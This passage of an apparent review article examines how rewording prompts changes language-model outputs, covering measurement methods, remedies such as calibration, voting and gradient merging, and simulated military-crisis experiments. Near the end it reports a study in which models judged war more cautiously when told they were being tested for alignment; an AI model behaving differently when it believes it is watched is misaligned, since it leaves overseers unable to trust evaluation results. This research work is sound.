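The sum covers every subset S′ of S, including the empty one. Here |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the score when only the words in S′ are visible. Qin and colleagues also count effects that need only one word from a group, such as "terrible" or "awful" in a bad review.

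The effects in the example (0.2, 0.1 and 1.7) add up to the full score of 2.0. The formula defines the effects so that this works for any function, so the sum doesn't show that interactions describe the model faithfully, although the paper treats it as a guarantee that they do. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the models' scores closely, which is better evidence.

Capital letters in the template changed the model's answer to the egg-laying question described near the start. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so that combination of words no longer pointed to the right answer. These measurements describe what changed inside the model but don't explain why capital letters had that effect.

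The index of prompt sensitivity compares the size of each interaction under two templates, a and b:

change = |a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2)

Qin and colleagues average this over all interactions that are large under at least one of the templates, then over pairs of templates and over questions. The result runs from 0 to 2. In the example, the change is 0.03 for "lay" and "eggs" and 2 for the four-word group. Any change of sign counts as 2, so a fall from 0.52 to −0.06 counts as much as a fall to −0.52.

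When two templates produced different answers, about half of the large interactions changed sign, as would happen if the signs under the two templates were unrelated. Only 3% to 7% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original size.

Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled, or shrank by more than half. Qin and colleagues regard this as instability that comparing answers can't detect. That is plausible, but they don't test whether questions with unstable interactions are more likely to get a different answer under a third wording. The internal changes could instead cancel out and never affect the answer.

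### What goes with lower sensitivity

Qin and colleagues calculated the index for 50 open models, the newest from 2025, using five templates that differed only in capitals, colons and the format of the option labels. On the ARC science questions, the index ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Even 1.27 is high, because the index would have that value if every large interaction grew to about four and a half times its size.

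They identify four factors that go with lower sensitivity. The table gives an example and an exception or complication for each.

| Factor | Index on ARC | Exception or complication |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B: 1.66 before, 1.47 after | OLMoE rose slightly, from 1.71 to 1.72 |
| Larger scale | Qwen2.5: 1.68 with 0.5 billion parameters, 1.27 with 72 billion | OLMo-2 barely changed between 7 and 32 billion |
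| Dense architecture | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (dense): 1.48; Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (mixture of experts): 1.58 | Mistral's dense base model had a higher index than its mixture-of-experts one, 1.75 against 1.70 |
| Examples in the prompt | Lower in all models tested, usually with the biggest drop after the first example | The prompts with examples also had an extra instruction |

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses. Comparing a model before and after this training provides fairly strong evidence that something in the process reduces sensitivity. But developers often add other kinds of training, such as training on human preferences, so supervised fine-tuning may not account for the whole reduction.

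The evidence on how model size affects prompt sensitivity is mixed, and it is correlational because larger models can differ from smaller ones in other ways. Zhuo and colleagues found in 2024 that three Qwen1.5 chat models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, had similar PromptSensiScores.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its subnetworks. Qin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of architecture from that of size by comparing four pairs of models, each with one dense and one mixture-of-experts model that had similar numbers of active parameters. The mixture-of-experts model was more sensitive in every pair, although three of the four dense models had slightly more active parameters. They suggest that a new template may cause the same question to be sent to different subnetworks, but they didn't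 measure this.

Adding examples to a prompt while keeping the model the same could in principle show whether the examples cause a drop in sensitivity, but Qin and colleagues also added an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter. Pecher and colleagues found that naming the task and the permitted answers can greatly reduce sensitivity by itself, so the examples may not explain the whole drop. Zhuo and colleagues also saw the largest drop with the first example.

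All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable to begin with and improved little. An instruction such as "hold unless fired on from the north bank" depends on many words at once, so a larger model might still be unreliable with it, though the experiments didn't test this directly. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiments on open-ended requests, with paraphrased and reordered instructions, and reached the same conclusions, but mainly with Llama-2 models from 2023.

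Their results also raise doubts about using the distance between hidden states to compare models. In six of 15 pairs, changes in wording moved the final hidden states further in the fine-tuned version than in the base version, even though fine-tuned models generally had a lower index. A larger distance in one model than in another is therefore weak evidence of which is more sensitive, since the effect on the output also depends on the gradient. This doesn't contradict Liu and Chu's intervention, which worked within a single model.

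### Confidence

Zhuo and colleagues linked prompt sensitivity to low confidence in a 2024 study. They tested three open models, which are now old, on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They defined confidence as the probability of the model's most likely token, averaged over 12 prompt templates, and grouped the questions by PromptSensiScore.

| Model | Confidence on the least sensitive questions | Confidence on the most sensitive questions |
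|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| InternLM2-7B-Chat | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| InternLM2-20B-Chat | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Confidence was highest on the least sensitive questions in all three models. It differed little among the other groups, so it helps to separate stable questions from unstable ones but not to rank the unstable ones. The paper warns against comparing confidence between models.

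Zhuo and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity essentially reflects a model's confidence, but their evidence is only a correlation. Some correlation is expected, because rewording changes an answer most easily when the top options have nearly equal scores. Raising a model's confidence wouldn't necessarily make it more stable. For example, doubling all of a model's final scores would make its top answers more probable while also doubling every shift caused by rewording, so exactly the same answers would change at temperature zero.

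### Closed models

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work on closed commercial models. The bound and the intervention require access to hidden states, and the interaction index requires the probability of the correct answer for thousands of partly masked versions of each question. Developers often keep the size and architecture of their models secret too, so a buyer may not know which of the four factors apply.

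The general explanation probably extends to closed models, since they also choose among tokens by probability, and rewording a prompt can just as easily change their choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. The measurements may not extend to them, because the open models in these studies are much weaker than current commercial ones. Fine-tuning and scale clearly don't eliminate the problem, since Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were still sensitive to wording.

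Zhuo and colleagues compared the outputs of two closed models from 2024 with those of open ones on the HumanEval programming problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a PromptSensiScore of 0.14 and GPT-4o had 0.15. Llama3-70B-Instruct was less sensitive, at 0.07, but also less accurate on average (71%, against 76% and 80% for the closed models). GPT-4o was more sensitive partly because it often solved hard problems under some prompt templates, while the Llama model tended to fail them under every template.

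## Trials of ways to reduce prompt sensitivity

Developers can try to reduce prompt sensitivity by training a model on varied wordings or, once it is in use, by changing its prompts or combining its outputs. Most trials of these remedies used small open models, and no remedy eliminated the problem.

### Fixed templates and rewritten prompts

The simplest remedy is to put every request into one fixed template. This standardizes the instructions and layout, but users still word the part they type. The template's performance may also depend on its exact wording. *Beyond Magic Words* argues that programs that search for good prompts focus on accuracy and seldom check whether a paraphrase of the best prompt would work as well. Replacing the model usually requires a new search for a template. When Sadrieh identified the best template for each dataset on two small models, the choices matched on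 only about 30% of the datasets.

A program can also rewrite each prompt before the model receives it. The program in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* adds technical terms and explicit instructions. It cut the variance of scores on programming tasks by up to 40.7%, which is a reduction of about 23% in the standard deviation. But the rewriting could change what the user asked for.

Lowering the temperature makes repeated runs more alike, but different wordings can still produce different answers. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) concludes that settings like temperature can't make a model consistent across paraphrases.

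### Examples in the prompt

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested the effect of putting four solved examples before each question. They used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and 11 datasets with 5 to 15 templates each. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely a reply's wording matches the reference answer.

| Model | Average score, without and with examples | Best template minus worst, without and with examples |
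|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.45, 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06, 0.38 | 0.11, 0.27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.09, 0.46 | 0.19, 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.05, 0.19 | 0.06, 0.24 |

The examples raised every average, but they narrowed the gap between templates only for Qwen3-8B. The other three models had small gaps without examples because they failed under every template. The examples came from the test data and included the correct answers, which a real user might not have. They also make every prompt longer, so the model has more text to process with each request.

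### Calibration and averaging

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to reduce prompt sensitivity. They tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 52 multiple-choice and classification tasks. For each task they used ten prompt formats that differed only in features such as separators, spacing, capitals and option labels. The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples.

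Batch calibration corrects for a template that pushes the model toward one answer. A program averages the log probability of each possible answer over a batch of inputs, then subtracts that average from the answer's log probability on each input. Suppose a template produces averages of −0.5 for "urgent" and −1.0 for "routine". If one report gets −0.6 for "urgent" and −0.8 for "routine", "urgent" scores higher before calibration. After the subtraction, the scores are −0.1 for "urgent" and 0.2 for "routine", so the tool picks "routine".

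A template ensemble runs each input through several templates and averages the probabilities. The comparison also included fine-tuning on varied formats with LoRA, which reduces the compute needed by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed.

| Remedy | Performance spread against the baseline | Accuracy against the baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Smaller on 6 of 8 models | Higher on all 8 | Almost no extra computing, but needs answer probabilities |
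| Template ensemble | Smaller on 4 of 8 | Lower | One run per template, and needs answer probabilities |
| LoRA on varied formats | Smaller on 1 of 8, larger on 1 | Much higher | Training and labeled data |

The table counts only statistically significant changes in spread. Seleznyov and colleagues also tried penalizing answers whose probability changed when they replaced random tokens in the input. This method took several runs per input and had the worst average rank of the five they ranked.

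Batch calibration did best overall, but it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. When the researchers changed the test sets so that one answer was correct 90% of the time, calibration fell behind the plain baseline. A tool that screens reports for rare threats would have the same problem. If 90% of incoming reports are routine, a high average probability for "routine" is correct, and subtracting it would create false alarms.

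LoRA's accuracy depended on its training data. When Seleznyov and colleagues trained the models on an outside dataset instead, accuracy fell below the baseline.

They also found that all eight models were more sensitive to format when the models wrote out an answer than when a program compared the probabilities of the options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points for written answers and 1.5 points for probabilities. Written answers had to match the reference exactly, so some of the difference may come from correct answers that the program marked wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* found this problem in other tests.

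### Voting over several wordings

Closed models often don't reveal their probabilities, which rules out calibration and averaging. Majority voting needs only the answers. Suppose a tool chooses between two actions, and each of three wordings leads to the wrong one 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong when exactly two wordings err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

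If three wordings each err on 10% of requests and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs 2.8% of the time. If all three err on the same requests, the vote errs 10% of the time, and the two extra runs don't reduce errors. Real cases probably lie in between. If 5% of requests fail under every wording and the remaining errors are independent, the vote errs about 5.8% of the time.

One bad template also does less harm under voting than under averaging. If two templates give the right answer a probability of 55% and a third gives it 5%, the average is 38%, so averaging picks the wrong answer. Voting picks the right one by two to one. Seleznyov and colleagues traced the lower accuracy of their averaged ensembles to single bad templates of this kind.

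The voting tests covered ten of the tasks and used GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two leading models of early 2025, since overtaken. Without voting, the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

| Model | Average spread, without and with voting | Accuracy, without and with voting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 points, 2.8 points | 74.1%, 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 points, 1.8 points | 62.4%, 62.5% |

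Voting made the models' answers more consistent but hardly more accurate, which suggests that the models mostly got the same questions wrong whichever template was used. But voting makes a model less accurate on tasks where it is usually wrong, and those losses could have canceled out gains elsewhere. The templates differed only in format, and paraphrases might produce more independent errors.

### Training on varied wordings

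Sadrieh's thesis, submitted in July 2026, compares ways of training a model to be less sensitive. He trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with different kinds of tasks, using templates written by people. The methods were:

- **One template:** ordinary fine-tuning with a single template per dataset.
- **Shuffled templates:** the same questions in several templates, mixed at random.
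- **One template per batch:** the same material, but each group of questions processed together shares a template.
- **Consistency penalty (PPCL):** training minimizes the error on the correct answer plus a penalty for differences between the output probabilities under different templates. The penalty is zero when the probabilities are identical.
- **Contrastive training (CoIN):** training also pulls together the hidden states for one question in two templates and pushes apart those for different questions.
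- **Gradient merging:** Sadrieh's own method, in two versions called Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE.

Gradient merging addresses conflicts between templates during training. For each parameter, the gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the model's error. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates had gradients in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients of all the templates, which made the combined adjustment about 20% smaller than a typical single template's.

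Prompt-TIES replaces the average with three steps:

1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's values to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the values with the same sign as the total.

Suppose three templates give one parameter the values 4, 2 and −3. The ordinary average is 1. The total, 3, is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only the positive values, 4 and 2, which gives 3. Prompt-DARE drops a random 20% of the values instead of the smallest ones and scales up the rest to compensate.

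Sadrieh's main measure of sensitivity is the variance of a question's scores across templates, averaged over the questions the model answered acceptably under at least one template. If answers are marked right or wrong, a question the model answers correctly under half the templates has a variance of 0.25. Each cell below gives the average score, then this average variance.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
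|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 0.48, 0.149 | 0.52, 0.133 | 0.64, 0.036 | 0.58, 0.033 |
| Shuffled templates | 0.52, 0.114 | 0.55, 0.124 | 0.66, 0.031 | 0.60, 0.033 |
| One template per batch | 0.54, 0.115 | 0.54, 0.124 | 0.65, 0.029 | 0.58, 0.033 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.52, 0.124 | 0.51, 0.143 | 0.65, 0.022 | 0.57, 0.036 |
| Contrastive training | 0.51, 0.119 | 0.54, 0.130 | 0.64, 0.035 | 0.59, 0.030 |
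| Prompt-TIES | 0.50, 0.067 | 0.54, 0.056 | 0.64, 0.026 | 0.55, 0.034 |

Training on several templates instead of one raised the average score but did little to reduce the variance on most models. Compared with shuffled templates, Prompt-TIES cut the variance by 41% on Llama 3.2 1B and 55% on Qwen3-0.6B, but slightly lowered the average score. Gradient merging is described in the thesis's text as the most accurate method on Qwen3-0.6B, but shuffled templates score slightly higher in its results table.

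The size of the improvement depends heavily on the scoring. An answer counts as acceptable if its word-overlap score is at least 0.375, and a wrong answer can reach that by sharing words with the right one. If the measure includes only questions that got a perfect score under at least one template, the reductions shrink to 21% and 40%. When Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of scoring written replies, the variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 on the small Llama model and from 0.064 to 0.063 on the small Qwen model.

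Some of the added stability also comes from consistent errors. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the model trained with shuffled templates was especially unstable. One asked whether a couple getting engaged would more likely lead to planning a wedding or taking some time apart. The shuffled-template model chose the wedding under three of seven templates. The Prompt-TIES model chose time apart under all seven, so the variance on that question fell to zero. Across the six questions, correct answers rose from 20 to 29 out of 42, but Sadrieh chose these questions because the shuffled-template model was unstable on them, which favors the Prompt-TIES model in the comparison.

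The advantage of gradient merging disappeared on the two larger models. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which he used only for those models. Because model size and training method changed together, the trial doesn't show which was responsible. It is therefore unknown whether gradient merging would help a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

Gradient merging needs a separate gradient for each template, so ten templates require ten times as much memory for gradients. Training on several templates took six to ten hours per model, on one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the larger ones. Unlike voting, none of these training methods requires extra computation when the model is used.

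### Why the penalties did poorly

The consistency penalty worked best on Llama 3.1 8B but made both Qwen models less accurate and more variable than ordinary fine-tuning with one template. Sadrieh found that it made the Llama models' outputs more consistent on the kinds of tasks they had trained on, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. A consistency penalty tested by Seleznyov and colleagues also gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than LoRA on varied formats alone.

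Contrastive training separated the hidden states by question when the model was given both the prompt and its answer, but much less when it was given only the prompt, as it is in use. When Sadrieh instead applied the training to the hidden states at the end of the prompt, they separated well, but neither accuracy nor variance improved.

Sadrieh and Štefánik repeated much of this comparison in September 2026 but left out gradient merging. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of performance. They favor one template per batch, whereas the thesis recommends shuffling. In the thesis, the two approaches' average scores differ by less than two points on every model, so a developer could reasonably use either.

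Other training methods have had modest or less certain results. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, train a model against small shifts in its internal representation of a prompt, chosen to mimic paraphrases that worsen its replies. Under the worst wording, the model's replies beat a reference 0.5 to 4 points more often than they did with ordinary fine-tuning. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made small models as consistent as much larger ones. But *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that low sensitivity after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show what the training changed, so researchers need to measure the same model before and after.

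### Losing differences that matter

The main objection to these remedies is that a model made insensitive to wording may miss a difference that matters. A unit told to "hold fire until the convoy stops" should expect to fire later, while a unit told to "hold fire unless the convoy stops" should fire only if the convoy stops, which may never happen. The orders differ by one word, and a model trained to treat similar prompts alike might give the same advice for both.

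The risk depends partly on the training pairs. A consistency penalty trains the model to give identical outputs for any two prompts labeled as equivalent, including mislabeled pairs like some of those in PromptSET. Voting has a similar weakness if a program writes the extra wordings. If two of three versions change "unless" to "until", their answers will outvote the answer to the user's actual request. Remedies that vary only the fixed template are safer in this respect because they don't change the user's words.

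Contrastive training offers some protection because it also teaches the model to distinguish between different questions. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which this approach raised average accuracy by 2.5% over continued instruction training. But that method creates contrasting prompts by keeping the instruction and changing the input, for example to another question from the dataset. Two unrelated questions are much easier to tell apart than two prompts that differ only in whether they say "until" or "unless".

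Neither of the two main comparisons tested for this problem. Seleznyov and colleagues changed only the format, and Sadrieh included no edits that changed the meaning of a request. Average accuracy mostly held up in Sadrieh's trial, so the models had not just started ignoring their input. But a failure on a few critical words would barely change an average over thousands of ordinary questions.

To detect such a failure, a trial would need pairs of prompts that differ by one important word, as well as pairs that mean the same thing. Suppose that before training, a model gives the same decision for 85% of the equivalent pairs and correctly changes its decision for 90% of the others. After training, the figures are 97% and 70%. A test that used only the equivalent pairs would show a clear improvement, even though the model now misses three times as many changes in its orders.

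## Experiments with simulated military decisions

Requests for military advice rarely have a known correct answer, so researchers describe an invented crisis to a model, ask it what to do, and compare its recommendations with one another. In the most direct test of rewording, Shrivastava and colleagues in 2024 gave models twenty wordings of one naval crisis and let them answer in free text. Those models are now obsolete. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 use newer models but mostly address related questions, such as how much each fact affects a model's recommendations.

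### Fixed lists of actions

Earlier simulations had models choose actions from a list. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a model each controlled an invented nation, and their options included peace negotiations, trade restrictions and invasion. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern.

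Rivera and colleagues also checked whether their prompt had shaped the results. They ran eight versions of it, including the original, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, with ten simulations of each version. They found few statistically significant differences and concluded that their method was fairly robust to these changes.

The check could reliably detect only large effects. With ten simulations per version, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations between two versions. Some versions also added text to the start of the prompt, which goes beyond rewording. An average over a whole simulation can also stay the same while individual decisions change, as accuracy often did in the benchmark experiments.

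Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* summarizes their finding that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Such a shift may be reasonable, since a different scenario can call for a different response.

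A fixed list makes decisions easy to compare, but Shrivastava and colleagues dropped it because a planning tool would probably write its advice in sentences.

### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

In the scenario, the model advises the President of the United States during a confrontation in 2026. Chinese militia vessels maneuver dangerously close to American warships, and Chinese fighters lock their missile systems onto American ships and aircraft. A damaged destroyer tries to return to port. The militia fires light weapons at a helicopter bringing extra security personnel to the destroyer, and the American commander decides not to fire back. The model must then recommend one or more courses of action in a short paragraph and explain its reasoning in a few sentences.

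Shrivastava and colleagues first measured how much a model's responses vary when the same prompt is repeated. They collected 20 responses from each of five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) at temperature 1, the default. They compared the recommendations using one minus BERTScore, the measure described earlier. All five models scored above 0.25, the measure's threshold for a difference in meaning.

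As the scenario continues, an American destroyer opens fire and causes heavy casualties among the militia. In one version China then withdraws its vessels and calls for calm, and in the other it claims control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. After either version, the recommendations varied less than they had at the start. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable responses than a general description of a crisis. If so, some of the initial variation arose because the first question had several defensible answers.

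Replacing the country names with colors made no significant difference for most models. Lowering the temperature reduced the variation, but the four OpenAI models still scored above the threshold at a temperature of 0.2, the lowest setting in that experiment.

### What a score of 0.25 means

The threshold comes from a validation experiment. GPT-4o mini answered the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, at four lengths ranging from one sentence to a paragraph. It then edited each answer in several ways, and Shrivastava and colleagues compared each edited text with the original.

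| Edit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.08 |
| Reorder clauses or sentences | 0.17 |
| Change the meaning but keep the structure | 0.37 |

The measure handled synonyms well, even clumsy ones, as when one answer changed "running a red light" to "running a crimson light". The threshold of 0.25 lies between the scores for reordering and the scores for changed meaning.

The threshold from this experiment is hard to apply to military advice because some of the edits that changed the meaning also changed the subject. One turned an answer about peanut butter into an answer about chocolate, which replaces more words than changing "advance" to "withdraw" would. The measure could therefore miss a reversed order, even though the experiment suggests it would detect one.

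The threshold could also be too low for the wargame. Every pair in the validation was a text and an edited copy of it, so the two shared much of their wording. Two recommendations that a model writes separately will differ more in wording, even when they propose the same action. The validation included no such pairs, so it can't show what score they would normally get.

The example pairs that Shrivastava and colleagues publish give some idea.

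| Score | Model and prompts | What both recommend | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, two wordings | Open direct communication and send more ships | One adds the aim of deterring aggression |
| 0.25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, same prompt | Express regret, propose talks, keep forces in place | One spells out an exception for direct threats |
| 0.39 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, same prompt | Contact the other side and protect personnel | One asks for a ceasefire |
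| 0.47 | GPT-4o, two wordings | Open talks and reinforce the task force | One authorizes non-lethal measures |
| 0.65 | GPT-4o, same prompt | Seek talks | One pulls the task force back, the other keeps it in a defensive posture |
| 0.72 | GPT-4o mini, same prompt | Signal a wish to de-escalate | One sends more ships to ensure overwhelming force, the other moves the task force away |

The pairs at 0.39 and 0.47 are above the threshold, but a commander would probably read each pair as much the same plan. In the last two rows, the ships would move differently. A few selected examples can't establish a better threshold, but these suggest that a score a little above 0.25 is weak evidence of a different decision.

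The prompt was the same both times in the last pair, so the choice between opposite movements depended on chance. Even this pair doesn't show that either recommendation was wrong, because experts could disagree about whether to reinforce or withdraw in such a crisis.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a stricter method that sorts responses into groups with the same meaning. A second model checks whether each of two texts implies the other, and if so they go into one group. The inconsistency score is then

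Σ (n − |Cᵢ|) / (n² − n)

n is the number of responses and |Cᵢ| is the size of the group that contains response i. The result is the share of response pairs that fall into different groups. With 20 responses in two groups of ten, it would be 100 of 190 pairs, or 0.53.

In practice the scores were so high that the method couldn't distinguish between models. Each paragraph contained several details, and two paragraphs rarely had exactly the same ones, so the checker rarely classified them as implying each other. A looser rule, which required only one text to imply the other and no contradiction between them, didn't help. The published results therefore rely on BERTScore.

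### Twenty wordings of one crisis

For the rewording experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote two alternatives to every bullet point in the description of the crisis, using synonyms and different sentence structures. They then built 20 prompts by choosing randomly among the three versions of each point. About a third of the points in any two prompts would therefore have had identical wording, so the experiment may understate the effect of rewording everything.

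Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature zero. The recommendations still differed by more than 0.25 on average, but they varied significantly less than 20 answers to a single prompt did at temperature 1. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, rewording the prompt produced about as much variation as repeating one prompt at temperature 0.2. For GPT-4, it produced less.

A temperature of 0.2 adds little randomness. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by 1 point, the program picks the lower-scoring token about 27% of the time at temperature 1, but only 0.7% of the time at temperature 0.2. So for these models, temperature affected the text of the advice much more than the choice among equivalent wordings did.

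In the abstract, Shrivastava and colleagues state that the inconsistency from equivalent prompts "can exceed response inconsistency from temperature sampling" for most of the models. In the detailed results, they conclude nearly the opposite, that any temperature of 0.2 or higher causes more inconsistency than rewording that preserves meaning. The NeurIPS conference website omits the abstract's claim, but Stanford University's page for the paper still includes it. The detailed results are the better source for citing the experiment.

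The results also depend on the assumption that a model gives the same output each time a prompt is repeated at temperature zero. Shrivastava and colleagues excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from this part of the study because its developer doesn't guarantee this, which left four models, all from OpenAI. Their outputs may also have varied between repeats, as they did for the model Thinking Machines tested, so some of the differences attributed to wording may be repeat variation.

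An actual tool might well run above temperature zero while its users word their requests differently, but the experiment didn't test this combination. Together, the two would presumably cause at least as much variation as either alone. The total could be less than their sum, because a reworded prompt may lead to advice that random sampling would sometimes have produced anyway.

### Other crises, roles and countries

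A second experiment changed more than the wording, combining five crises, two roles and two countries into another 20 prompts. The crises included a dispute between Greece and Turkey over waters near Cyprus and one between the United States and Russia over Ukraine. The model either advised one of the two countries or acted as its automated decision-maker, whose orders took effect without question. Shrivastava and colleagues masked the country names before comparing the responses.

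These changes caused more variation than rewording did. For three of the four models, the variation was similar to that from repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it was similar to that at 1.2. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo varied significantly more than it had with the original prompt at temperature 1.

Shrivastava and colleagues expected the same decision in every case because the sequence of incidents didn't change, although they acknowledge that what a model has learned about each conflict might matter. That expectation is hard to defend, because Greece doesn't have the same forces or allies as the United States, and an adviser should perhaps be more cautious if nobody will review the order. The abstract's phrase "different levels of ablations" covers both experiments, but only the first measures prompt sensitivity.

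### Ranking instead of writing

The models also ranked 19 actions from most to least reasonable, from a high-level visit to a full nuclear attack. To compare two rankings, Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled Kendall's τ:

inconsistency = (1 − τ)/2

Without ties, this equals the share of action pairs that appear in opposite order in the two rankings. Nineteen actions form 171 pairs, so a score of 0.10 would mean that about 17 pairs changed order.

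GPT-4 was among the most consistent models when it ranked actions, but not when it wrote free text. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent at ranking. A tool's consistency therefore depends on its output format as well as its model, so a test with fixed options may not predict how consistent its written advice will be.

The ranking score counts a swap between the two least reasonable actions the same as a swap between the top two, although a commander who acts on the first recommendation would notice only the latter. Listing the actions in the opposite order made GPT-4o mini more consistent, but Shrivastava and colleagues did not test this on other models.

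### Responding to the facts

*The Prompt War* (2025) tested whether models change their advice when the facts change, as a useful tool should. It asked six models to rate their support for a military intervention from 0 to 100. Seven facts could each be high or low: the probability of victory, domestic support, military casualties, civilian casualties at home, civilian casualties abroad, economic shock, and international sanctions. Each model rated all 128 combinations ten times.

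On average across the models, a high probability of victory raised the score by 12.6 points, strong domestic support raised it by 14.3, and high civilian casualties abroad lowered it by 5.8. The order of the facts by influence was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.78.

Adding up the effects of the seven facts explained 62% to 86% of the variation in scores for five of the models, but only 6% for GPT-5. GPT-5 usually answered 0, but its scores went as high as 92. The remaining 94% could come from facts that matter only in combination or from variation between repeated runs of the same prompt, and the published analysis doesn't separate the two. The paper's claim that model outputs are "stable" is therefore weakest for GPT-5, the most advanced OpenAI model it tested.

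In one case, the form of a fact also seemed to matter. Describing the economic shock as high instead of low reduced GPT-5 mini's score by 4.8 points, but when the prompt gave the shock as a number, increasing it had no measurable effect. The comparison isn't exact, because the test with numbers kept all the other facts favorable to intervention. Still, a planner who writes "severe losses" might get different advice from one who gives a figure for the same situation.

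*The Prompt War* shows how models weigh facts under one wording of its vignettes. It doesn't report a test with reworded vignettes, so the weights might differ under another wording.

### One added sentence

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested the effect of adding one sentence to a prompt while keeping the facts the same. The experiment covered 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so it is much more current than the Taiwan Strait test. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each of five facts could be high or low, which gives 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times with the extra sentence and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

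Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Scores fell for all 20 models, by between 5 and 27 points. Each model made 320 judgments in each condition, so variation between repeats is very unlikely to explain a drop in all 20.

The sentence also changed how much each fact affected the scores. Scores were lower and closer together with the sentence, so Chupilkin expressed the effects in standard deviations of each model's scores in each condition. The table shows the size of the effect of changing each fact from low to high.

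| Fact | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12, mainly because the probability of success had less effect. The small increase in the effect of civilian victims could be due to chance.

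The added sentence goes beyond rewording because it tells the model why someone is asking, and a model might reasonably treat this as an instruction to put human values first. The experiment did not test a neutral sentence of similar length, so it doesn't show which words caused the change or whether another addition would have had a similar effect. But the facts about the war stayed the same, and a staff officer would not expect a remark about testing to alter a recommendation. The result also casts doubt on any safety test that announces its purpose, since the same tool may be more likely to recommend force in ordinary use.

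In research by the company Vals AI, the framing of a request also affected whether models answered targeting questions, as Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*.

### Gains and losses

A prompt can state the same probability as a gain ("80% of the patrol will return") or a loss ("20% of the patrol will not return"). *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models with such pairs in four domains of high-stakes advice. The category of the recommendation differed between the two versions in about 37% of comparisons.

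Fixed templates don't seem to be the cause. With GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers wrote conversational versions of 32 scenarios, and the category still changed in about 34% of comparisons.

This evidence compares categories of advice, so it measures a change of decision more directly than a BERTScore does. But each comparison pairs one response to the gain wording with one response to the loss wording, so the 37% also includes any variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

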